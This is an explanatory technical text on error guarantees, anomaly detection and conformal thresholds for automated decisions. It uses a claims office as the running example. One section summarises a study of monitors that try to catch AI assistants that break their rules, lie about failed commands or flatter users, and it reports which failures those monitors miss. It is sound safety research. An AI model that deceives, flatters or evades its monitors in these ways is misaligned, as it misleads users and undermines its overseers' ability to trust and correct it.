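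The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the method to Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the older algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv. The table shows coverage, with the average error rate among accepted labels in brackets.

| Task and model | Error limit | Error rate with no selection | Auto-labelling method | Selection with Guaranteed Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-34 | 10% | 26.7% | 64.6% (9.8%) | 58.0% (7.5%) |
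| Medical questions, Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.4% | 38.3% (9.9%) | 15.7% (4.6%) |
| Hard mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.0% | 51.3% (4.7%) | 1.2% (11.3%) |

Part of the gain comes from the weaker guarantee, which lets the new method use nearly the whole limit on average. The correction for accuracy also matters, since on the photographs the method accepted 79% of the correct labels, compared with 45% for the uncorrected Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In a test on the medical questions, increasing the calibration set from 100 to 500 cases made the results much more stable, and increasing it to 1,000 helped only a little more.

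### The guarantees side by side

The last column uses the office's four cut-offs and a 2% limit.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | Assumption | Cut-off and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold, tested in a fixed order | Long-run accepted-set error rate | In at least 95% of calibration sets | Independent draws from one distribution | 0.95, 50% |
| LEC | Chance that an accepted case is wrong | On average over calibration sets and new cases | Exchangeability, plus a correction missing from the proof | 0.95, 50% |
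| Marginal deployment risk | Loss per incoming case | On average over calibration sets and new cases | Exchangeability | 0.90, 65% |
| Selective deployment risk | Loss per accepted case in a batch, with empty batches as zero | On average over calibration sets and batches | Exchangeability | Depends on the batch |
| False labelling rate | Share of wrong labels among those accepted in a batch, with empty batches as zero | On average over calibration sets and batches | Independent draws from one distribution | 0.95, 50%, if scores are distributed as before |

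The extra coverage in the third row comes from limiting a different quantity, so it does not show that the method is more efficient. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that limit the loss over all cases from its own, which gives a joint guarantee on the error among accepted cases and the acceptance rate.

### What none of them covers

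A limit on an average does not apply to each claim, and claims just above the cut-off are usually riskier than the rest.

The guarantees also don't limit the errors in any one month. If the office accepts 500 claims a month and the true error rate is exactly 2%, the monthly rate will almost certainly exceed 2% at least once a year. Even if the true rate is 1.2%, the monthly rate will exceed 2% in about 4% of months.

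Rare but disastrous errors can also stay within the limit. If every error counts as 1, wrongly refusing a family whose house burned down counts the same as overpaying for a broken window. Scoring errors by severity helps, but a limit of 0.02 per accepted claim still allows an error with the maximum loss of 1 in every 50 accepted claims if the rest are harmless. A separate limit for disastrous errors needs far more data. To show with 95% confidence that they affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted claims, the office would need about 30,000 accepted claims without one.

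Every guarantee in the table assumes that new claims resemble the old ones. Bai and Jin, as well as Aldirawi and colleagues, extend their methods to some changes in the mix of inputs by weighting the calibration cases. Weighting does not help if a court ruling changes the right answer for the same claim.

### Subgroups and separate thresholds

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. Suppose the office has accepted 10,000 claims, a tenth of them from small businesses:

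| Group | Accepted claims | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Small businesses | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The office meets its 2% target, but small businesses face nine times the error rate of households. Raising the shared cut-off to catch the business errors would send many sound household claims to review.

Instead, the office can set a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration claims. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* includes a version of its method that does this. Each group then needs roughly as much data as the office needed for a single threshold. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration claims accepted at 0.95 come from small businesses, the office has too few from that group to certify a 2% error rate, even if none is wrong. The office can verify more small-business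 claims, as long as it picks them at random within the group.

LEC would pass those 100 business claims if they contained one error, since 2 ≤ 2. The 95% upper bound on their error rate would be 4.7%, so passing is weak evidence that the group is safe.

Certifying several groups at once also requires a Bonferroni correction. With ten groups, the correction raises the minimum for a 2% limit from 149 error-free claims per group to 263. The office must define the groups before looking at the errors, and it cannot cover every possible group, because each customer belongs to many (by region, age, type of claim and so on) and the narrowest combinations contain only a few claims.

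Claims from some groups are harder to decide because their records contain less useful information. A stricter threshold can still bring their error rate down to the target, but it sends more of their claims to review. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) gives an example with two overlapping categories in which even the best possible classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. Reaching a 5% error rate would require reviewing about 43% of cases. If business claims are this ambiguous, holding them to the same error rate as household claims makes business customers wait for a reviewer much more often.

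## Measuring how unusual a case is

Every guarantee so far assumes that new claims resemble the old ones. A surprise score tests this assumption one claim at a time, and the simplest kind scores each field separately.

### Checking single values

A range check flags a number outside limits based on past cases, and a list check flags a category that never appeared in them. If the claim form has a field for the damaged item, the home-battery claim fails the list check. DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, a user guide for a commercial machine-learning platform, describes both checks. The platform can calculate the numeric limits from the training data, while the user lists the permitted categories. When a value breaks a rule, the platform can replace the model's output, return an error or just record the event. The guide's recommended rule for inputs covers only the most important numeric field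 and only records violations, so the office would still act on the model's output.

Some values are impossible regardless of past cases, such as 30 February or a repair dated before the leak. The office has to write the rules that reject them by hand, because odd values in the data can distort limits learned from it. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2025) mentions a commercial dataset that used dates in January 2655 as codes for conditions such as "unknown". If the latest date in that dataset set the upper limit, a claim with its year mistyped as 2206 would pass the check.

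Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If checks on 20 unrelated fields each flag 1% of ordinary claims, about 18% of ordinary claims will fail at least one check.

### Ordinary values in an odd combination

Suppose past claims for floor damage cover 10 square metres on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4. Repairs cost 1,200 on average, with a standard deviation of 400. A new claim is for 1,800 to repair 4 square metres. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. Many genuine claims are that far from average, so both values pass a range check. But larger repairs usually cost more, and past repairs of 4 square metres cost about 720.

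Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

> *D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of the claim's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each field varies and how the fields vary together. With two fields, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the number of standard deviations from each average, and ρ the correlation between the fields. The formula becomes:

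> *D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the new claim and a claim for the same amount on a larger floor give:

> 4 square metres for 1,800: (2.25 + 3.60 + 2.25) ÷ 0.36 = 22.5
>
> 16 square metres for 1,800: (2.25 − 3.60 + 2.25) ÷ 0.36 = 2.5

The distance is 4.7 for the smaller floor and 1.6 for the larger one. If the two fields jointly follow a bell curve, about 1 in 77,000 claims are at least as far out as the smaller floor, and about 29% are at least as far out as the larger one.

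The method can be misleading because it measures distance from a single centre. If the office handles many small household claims, many large commercial ones and almost nothing in between, a claim in the gap lies close to the overall average and looks ordinary. A few extreme past claims can also inflate Σ and make other strange claims seem closer to the centre. The minimum covariance determinant is less sensitive to such extremes because it estimates μ and Σ from the most tightly grouped part of the data.

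### Neighbours, density and isolation

Nearest-neighbour distance scores a new claim by its distance to the *k*th-nearest past claim, or by its average distance to the nearest *k*. It doesn't measure from a centre, so a claim in the gap between household and commercial claims scores high because it is far from all of them. The office must first put the fields on comparable scales, or a field measured in pounds will outweigh one measured in metres.

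Some kinds of claim are naturally more varied than others. Suppose household claims typically lie 0.1 apart and commercial claims 1 apart. A claim that lies 0.5 from the nearest household claims is odd, but its nearest-neighbour distance is only half that of an ordinary commercial claim. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around a claim with the density around its neighbours:

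> reachability distance from A to B = distance from A to B, or distance from B to its own *k*th-nearest neighbour if that is larger
>
> local density of A = 1 ÷ average reachability distance from A to its *k* nearest neighbours
>
> local outlier factor of A = average local density of those neighbours ÷ local density of A

The odd household claim scores about 5, and the ordinary commercial claim about 1.

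Isolation forest uses no distances at all. It picks a field at random, cuts the range of that field at a random point, and repeats this on each side until every case stands alone. Unusual cases need fewer cuts. If 99 claims lie between 0 and 1,000 and one is for 10,000, the first cut on that field separates the large claim about 90% of the time. The method also catches odd combinations. In the floor example, a cut at 6 square metres leaves claims that nearly all cost less than 1,300, so a second cut can easily isolate the one for 1,800. The program builds many such trees from random samples and computes:

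> score = 2^(−average number of cuts ÷ *a*)

The constant *a* is the expected number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A claim that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs 4 scores 0.76.

### Surprisal and conviction

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability:

> *I* = −log *P*

Surprisal is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of several independent events occurring together is the sum of their surprisals, because their probabilities multiply.

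Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues (2023), in *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning*, use surprisal to measure the distance between cases, and Hazard and colleagues develop the idea further. For each field, they estimate δ, the typical error in predicting that field from similar cases. They assume that the chance of an error larger than a given size falls exponentially, which leads to a simple result:

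> surprisal of a difference = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ δ

If the typical error in repair cost is 50, a difference of 200 between two claims has a surprisal of 4 nats. If the typical error is 400, the same difference has a surprisal of 0.5 nats. Adding the surprisals for all fields gives a distance between the claims that does not depend on the fields' units. The full formula also allows for uncertainty in the recorded values, which matters mainly when the difference is small.

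Conviction is the ratio of expected to observed surprisal:

> conviction = expected surprisal ÷ observed surprisal

For a whole claim, the observed surprisal is its average distance from the most similar past claims. The expected surprisal is the same average calculated for those neighbours. Conviction is expected surprisal divided by observed surprisal, so if the neighbours average 2 nats and the new claim 5, its conviction is 0.4. Lower conviction means a more unusual claim, so the surprise score would be 1 ÷ conviction. Like the local outlier factor, conviction measures how unusual a claim is relative to its neighbours. Hazard and colleagues flag cases with a conviction of 0.5 or less, which worked best on their benchmark datasets, but an office would set its own cut-off from past cases.

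Very high conviction can also be suspicious because, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, it identifies cases that are unusually close to others. A forged claim copied from an old genuine one passes an ordinary surprise threshold, but adding an upper limit on conviction might catch it.

All ten researchers on the 2025 paper and six of the seven on the 2023 paper work for Howso, which sells the method. They stress that a user can trace every score back to particular past cases. This is an advantage for a reviewer, although ordinary nearest-neighbour methods share it.

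### Benchmarks for tables and text

Hazard and colleagues compared their method with 16 others on 41 datasets. They replaced the known anomalies with four types of artificial ones, including combinations of values that break the usual relationship between fields. The table gives selected methods' AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores as more unusual than a random ordinary case.

| Method | AUROC |
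|---|---|
| Howso's full method | 0.896 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.880 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.878 |
| Howso, surprisal contribution conviction only | 0.876 |
| Isolation forest | 0.851 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.814 |
| Howso, similarity conviction only | 0.772 |

The full method scored less than 0.02 higher than nearest-neighbour distance, in a test that its developers designed. Conviction alone did no better than nearest-neighbour distance. The paper gives the same formula for both versions of conviction, so the formula does not account for their different scores of 0.876 and 0.772.

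The strong result for nearest neighbours may also depend on the test. The methods for generating Howso's anomalies came from ADBench, the usual benchmark for detecting unusual cases in tables. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) examines that benchmark. Plain nearest-neighbour distance came second on ADBench in a 2024 comparison with more than 20 other methods. The winner was a newer method based on diffusion models, but one version of it ranks cases exactly by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours. A third successful method was trained only on artificial outliers, made by widening the spread of normal data. All three methods suit outliers that stand out in many fields at once, so Ding and colleagues infer that most outliers in ADBench are of this kind. A claim that is odd in only two of 50 fields is harder to detect.

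ADBench has only 57 datasets, some of which are near-duplicates. Almost every method does well on some of them, and almost none does better than guessing on others. *MacrOData* has 2,446 datasets, including 790 with real anomalies such as fraud and equipment faults.

For text such as support tickets, a language model can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, and the office can measure the distances between them. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) found that deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple methods such as nearest neighbours on these embeddings. The quality of the embeddings mattered much more than the choice of detector.

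### Why strange inputs can look likely

A density model estimates how likely each possible input is, but flagging only inputs with a low likelihood can miss unusual cases, because the likeliest single input may be one that never occurs. Suppose claims have 100 unrelated fields, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest for a claim with exactly average values in every field. Real claims nearly always lie about 10 units from that point, because small deviations in 100 fields add up. The density at that average point is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times higher than at a typical claim, so a form filled in entirely with average values would not be flagged.

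A typicality test would flag this form, because its distance from the centre is 0 instead of about 10. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the result depends on which property the test uses. The average of the 100 values is close to 0 for real claims and exactly 0 for the form, so a test based on the average would pass it.

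They also explain why even a perfect density model is not enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on a ratio:

> how common such inputs are among foreign cases ÷ how common they are among past cases

A density model estimates how likely a case is among past cases, but not how likely it is among out-of-distribution ones. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with the cats split evenly among 10 breeds and the dogs among 1,000. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of individual breeds rates every dog as much more unusual than every cat. That difference doesn't help detect an aeroplane, which is neither.

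Their experiments confirm that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted a density model to the internal features of an image classifier, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, it steadily improved at detecting out-of-distribution images. An image generator trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on photographs of textures.

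Errors in the density model can also cause too many false alarms when an organisation tests many cases together. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested batches of tabular records. With large enough batches, every detector exceeded its intended false-alarm rate because it detected small differences between the density model and the real data. On one dataset, with batches of 1,000 ordinary records, the paper's own method raised a false alarm 35% of the time, and a typicality test did so 74% of the time.

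### Scores from inside a network

A trained neural network offers two more kinds of surprise score. One is the energy score, which combines the numbers *z* that a classifier converts into probabilities, one for each answer:

> energy = −log(sum over all answers of exp(*z*))

Higher energy suggests a more unusual input. If *z* is 6 for "pay" and 2 for "refuse", the confidence is 0.98 and the energy is −6.0. If the values are 2 and −2, the confidence is still 0.98 but the energy is −2.0. Energy can therefore differ between cases that have the same probabilities, but it can fail in the same way as confidence. In the earlier logistic regression example, *z* kept growing as the measured quantity moved beyond all past values, so the most unusual inputs would have the lowest energy and look the most ordinary.

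The other approach measures distance between features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the answers. A common version calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each category and keeps the smallest:

> surprise = smallest value over categories of (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

Here *f* is the list of features for the new input and μ is the average for a category. Using a separate average for each category avoids the problem of the empty gap between household and commercial claims.

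### The case against these scores

Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input comes from a different source. Energy and similar scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known answer to give. It can be unsure about an ordinary input, like the water-stain claim, and confident about one from a different source, like the battery fire. Feature distance measures whether the features look unusual, but a classifier learns only the features that help separate its own categories, so the distance can miss other differences.

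They illustrated this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. When shown dogs, the network gave them nearly the same features as cats, because it had never needed to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three trained classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

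Larger models had similar problems. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of foreign images, using cut-offs that passed 95% of ordinary images. With the highest class probability as the score, these cut-offs also passed 66.5% of the foreign images on average. With energy and two other scores, they passed more than 60%. Ordinary images were also mistaken for foreign ones. Photographs that contained several objects lowered the models' confidence, and the scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

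They found the same weakness in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another passed at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. For questions based on Wikipedia, the paper's table gives 83% to 88%, although its main text says more than 92%. Passing the caption pairs means failing to detect a different source, but it doesn't necessarily let errors through, because the pairs pose the same task as the training data and the model may well judge many of them correctly.

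To separate the causes, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody knows the foreign images in advance. The classifier still made mistakes on difficult collections, which shows that the features had lost some of the necessary information. Mahalanobis distance did even worse because it also counted irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

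The usual remedies helped only in part:

- Adding a feature-based score to a confidence-based one improved detection of textures for some models, but gave no consistent gain elsewhere.
- Training a network to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection of most new categories. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
- Bayesian methods and groups of networks estimate how much the model's uncertainty would shrink with more data. As the training set grows, this uncertainty disappears, although foreign inputs do not.
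- An extra "anything else" category worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled the later ones. After training on cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", a network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models trained on more images did better. On one difficult collection, though, even a classifier trained on the largest model's features for both ordinary and foreign images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC of 1. Li and colleagues argue that no score based on those features can remove this error.

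The argument about lost information applies to a classifier's features, not to distances measured on the original fields of a claim. Irrelevant fields are still a problem, though. With 100 unrelated fields, *D*² averages 100 for ordinary claims, with a standard deviation of about 14. A claim with one value four standard deviations from average and 99 ordinary values has a *D*² of about 115, which is not unusual. A simple range check on that field would catch the claim, so an office should keep such checks alongside any combined score.

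### Replies and evidence from language models

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) attributes poor results to a different cause, a mistake in building the test. A detector of unusual documents had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unusual, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of ordinary documents included them. Removing the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. A claims office could make the same mistake by leaving known frauds among its reference claims and then testing whether the score detects fraud.

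This mistake probably does not explain the failures Li and colleagues found. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of ordinary and foreign datasets and found the warning sign in only one, which was difficult rather than contaminated. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had seen labelled foreign examples separated them from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran calls the two papers complementary, and these results support Li and colleagues' main argument.

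A score that misses many foreign cases can still be useful if it catches some that other checks miss. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this on conversations with AI assistants. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. These included tricks that make an assistant ignore its rules, lies about failed software commands, and extreme flattery. They then added two surprise scores to the guard model's own score. One was the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal representations of new conversations and of safe past ones. The other was perplexity, which comes directly from surprisal:

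> perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token, in nats)

Perplexity works best when many tokens (words or parts of words) are unusual, as in flattery, because a few strange ones have little effect on the average. If 200 tokens have a surprisal of 1 nat each, the perplexity is 2.7. Raising five of them to 10 nats increases it only to 3.4.

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often each monitor flagged unfamiliar but harmless text. The table gives results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

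| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The gains were modest but compared well with using a larger model. In another model family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The gains also varied by category. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share of rule-breaking tricks caught from 46.3% to 64.7%, but raised the share of insecure code caught only from 0% to 1.8%.

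Feng and colleagues' analysis of the internal representations fits the critique. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and so did some unfamiliar failures, such as flattery. Mahalanobis distance helped least with the failures along this line and most with those far from it. The guard model had apparently discarded differences irrelevant to its own task, as the image classifier had with cats and dogs.

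The Swahili test shows that a high surprise score can be weak evidence that something is wrong. An office that receives its first claims in a new language might send almost all of them to review, including those its model would have decided correctly. In the test, adding 20 safe examples removed most of the false alarms without reducing the average share of failures caught, so adding claims that reviewers have found harmless can quickly make the score more useful.

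## Setting the surprise threshold from past cases

The office set its confidence threshold by counting wrong outputs among past claims. It cannot count missed strange claims in the same way, because the strangest claims, such as the first home-battery fire, are not in the records. It can estimate misses only for the kinds of strange claim it has collected or invented. Nearly all past claims are ordinary, however, so the office can use them to measure how often a surprise threshold would send ordinary claims to review, and can therefore guarantee a limit on these false alarms.

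### The conformal p-value

The office first computes a surprise score for each of its 2,000 calibration claims, none of which it used to build the score. These claims do not need verified outcomes, because the surprise score does not depend on the right answer. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, then compare each new case with the past ones:

> *p* = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (number of past scores + 1)

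This conformal p-value is the new claim's rank expressed as a fraction, and a low value means the claim is surprising. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the office reviews every claim whose p-value is at most α.

To prove this, we rank the new score together with the 2,000 past ones, assuming that no two are equal. If the new claim is ordinary and exchangeable with the past ones, every ordering of the 2,001 scores is equally likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) shows, by counting the orderings, that the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 2,001 ranks. The chance that the new score is among the highest *k* is therefore *k* ÷ 2,001.

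For a 1% limit, the office flags a new claim when at most 19 past scores are as high as its own. The false-alarm rate is then 20 ÷ 2,001, or just under 1%. In the rule "accept if surprise ≤ *s*", *s* is therefore the 20th-highest past score. Using the 21st-highest would flag exactly 1% of the past claims, but the false-alarm rate for new ones would be 21 ÷ 2,001, or 1.05%.

Tied scores can only lower the false-alarm rate, according to *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language-model classifiers for email, but they can also make a detector useless. If 30 of 2,000 past claims share the highest possible score, a new claim with that score has a p-value of 31 ÷ 2,001, or 1.5%, so a 1% limit never flags anything. A calibration set with fewer than 99 scores causes the same problem, because even the most surprising claim then has a p-value above 1%.

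The guarantee holds however bad the detector is. If the office used random numbers as surprise scores, it would still flag at most 1% of ordinary claims, but it would catch only about 1% of strange ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that the quality of the score affects how many anomalies the method finds, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

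### The luck of one calibration set

The 1% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate is the share of all ordinary claims that would score above *s*. Across calibration sets, this rate follows a Beta distribution:

> false-alarm rate ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*)

Here *n* is the number of past scores and *k* is the rank of the score used as the threshold. The formula assumes independent claims and no tied scores. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects the formula to results from the 1940s.

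With *n* = 2,000 and *k* = 20, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points across calibration sets. It lies between 0.66% and 1.39% for 90% of these sets and exceeds 1% for about 47% of them.

An office that wants more certainty can choose a higher past score as its threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes a search that finds the right rank for any limit and confidence level. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the office would use the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th. The average false-alarm rate would fall to 0.65%, but the higher threshold would also miss more strange claims.

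The office again calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound, this time for 12 false alarms among 2,000 claims. The bound remains valid even though the threshold is one of the calibration scores, because the Beta distribution already allows for that. However, the office must fix the limit and confidence level before it sees the scores. Bates and colleagues also derive p-values that, with a chosen probability, are valid at every threshold at once, so the office can compare several thresholds before choosing one.

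### Several detectors at once

Suppose the office uses three detectors and sets each to flag 5% of ordinary claims. If they all flag the same claims, they flag 5% in total. If no two flag the same claim, they flag 15%. Independent detectors would flag 14.3%.

In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) used isolation forest, the local outlier factor and nearest-neighbour distance in this way. Ali notes that each method has its own limit but no limit covers all three together. The methods flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real cases with favourable outcomes from an income dataset, so the share flagged by at least one could be anywhere from 7.1% to 17.9%.

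The Bonferroni correction keeps the total at or below 5% by setting each detector to 1.67%. The office can instead combine the scores into one and calibrate only that score. The proof works for any score, so the 5% limit then holds however much the detectors overlap. The office still has to choose the combination method without using the calibration claims.

The choice of method affects which claims the office catches. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so it responds to several moderately low values. Bonferroni uses only the lowest. If three independent detectors give a claim p-values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.06, only Fisher's method flags it at a 5% limit. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50, only Bonferroni does.

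Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores to detect out-of-distribution images. Averaged over four collections of such images, the AUROC was 0.955 for Bonferroni, 0.967 for Fisher's method and 0.968 for their own method. Their method gives little weight to scores that make an image look more ordinary than average, so that one such score cannot cancel another that makes it look unusual.

### False discoveries in a batch

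A 1% false-alarm rate means that 1% of ordinary claims are flagged, but ordinary claims can still make up most of the flagged ones. Suppose the office rechecks 10,000 old claims, of which 100 are strange, and its threshold catches half of the strange ones. It flags 50 strange claims and 99 ordinary ones, so about two-thirds of the claims investigators check are false alarms.

The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged cases that are ordinary, with a batch that has no flags counting as zero. To limit it, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which:

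> *k*th-lowest p-value ≤ α × *k* ÷ *m*

The procedure then flags those *k* cases. The p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average under this kind of dependence. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated it on the Shuttle dataset with the false discovery rate limited to 20%. Of the flagged cases, 18% were ordinary, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies, which are evidently easy to find in that dataset.

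A large batch needs a large calibration set. With 2,000 past scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 2,001. In a batch of 10,000 with a 20% limit, a claim that scores above all past claims counts as a discovery only if at least 24 others also score above all past claims, or if the batch contains enough slightly less surprising claims.

The shared calibration set invalidates Fisher's method as a test of whether a batch contains any strange claims. An unlucky set shifts every p-value in the same direction, and these shifts add up. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test intended to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%.

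Knowing where strange cases tend to occur can help find them. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pair every new case with an ordinary past one. They divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where strange cases are more likely, such as in a district with a known fraud ring. If the new case is ordinary, each member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower result, so the number of pairs in which the past case has the lower result estimates the number of false discoveries. The method needs as many spare ordinary cases as there are new ones.

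Some claims are strange only in context, such as a claim for a frozen pipe in July. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) adapts the p-value to such cases.

### Strange claims already in the history

The guarantee assumes that the past scores come from ordinary claims. Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 were undetected frauds with the highest scores. The 20th-highest score is then only the 10th-highest among ordinary claims, and the false-alarm rate falls to 10 ÷ 1,991, or about 0.5%. This is still within the limit, but the threshold is too high and catches fewer new frauds.

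Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that strange cases among the past claims usually lower the false-alarm rate when they tend to score higher than ordinary ones. If they score lower, as forged copies of old claims would, they raise the rate slightly. For example, if 100 of the 2,000 past claims were such copies, the rate would rise from 1.00% to 1.05%.

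Deleting the highest past scores without checking them is worse than leaving them in. If all 2,000 claims are ordinary and the office deletes the top 20, a threshold recalculated for a 1% limit flags almost 2% of new ordinary claims. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring cases and remove only the strange ones. They tested this on six pairs of image collections, with a 1% limit. The table shows the false-alarm rate and, in brackets, the share of strange images caught, relative to leaving the past scores alone.

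| Treatment of past scores | 1% of past cases strange | 3% strange | 5% strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0.8% (1.00) | 0.5% (1.00) | 0.4% (1.00) |
| Delete the highest, unchecked | 1.7% (1.66) | 2.7% (2.79) | 3.6% (4.16) |
| Check the top 50 by hand | 1.0% (1.17) | 1.0% (1.52) | 0.8% (1.79) |
| Remove every strange case (ideal) | 1.0% (1.17) | 1.0% (1.55) | 0.9% (1.96) |

Deleting cases without checking them catches more strange images than the other methods, but only because it breaks the false-alarm limit. Checking 50 cases by hand came close to the ideal unless there were many strange ones. Using 50 randomly chosen cases as a small clean calibration set caught nothing, because the lowest possible p-value was about 2%. The proof covers checking at most α × (*n* + 1) cases, which is 20 for the claims office, although checking more also worked in the experiments.

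### Stale scores

When ordinary claims change, old scores give the wrong threshold. According to *ConformalGuard*, if the distribution of ordinary claims shifts by a total variation distance of ε (the largest change in the probability of any event), the false-alarm rate can rise above its limit, α, to α + ε. With a 1% limit, a shift of 0.02 could raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a way to check whether the p-values of new ordinary cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Of 500 recent claims that reviewers found ordinary, about 50 should have p-values of 0.10 or less. If 90 do, and the office chose the 500 at random rather than from the claims it had flagged, the past scores are probably out of date.

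If only the mix of claims has changed, weights can correct the p-value. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the formula, here written for scores that are higher for stranger cases:

> *p* = (weight of new case + total weight of past cases that score at least as high) ÷ (weight of new case + total weight of all past cases)

Suppose large claims have grown from 20% to 40% of the office's work. Dividing new frequencies by old ones gives each large claim a weight of 2 and each small one 0.75. Only 10 past claims, all large, score at least as high as a new large claim. The new claim's p-value is 22 ÷ 2,002, or 1.1%, compared with 0.55% without weights, so the office would no longer flag it at a 1% limit. The formula requires the true weights, which an office usually has to estimate.

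Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect of stale scores in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds based on training cases flagged 19.4% of ordinary test cases, when the target was 10%. Balachandran attributes this to drift, but the settings include standard image collections whose training and test images come from the same source. Part of the excess probably arose because Balachandran set the thresholds on the same cases used to scale the features, rather than on a separate calibration set.

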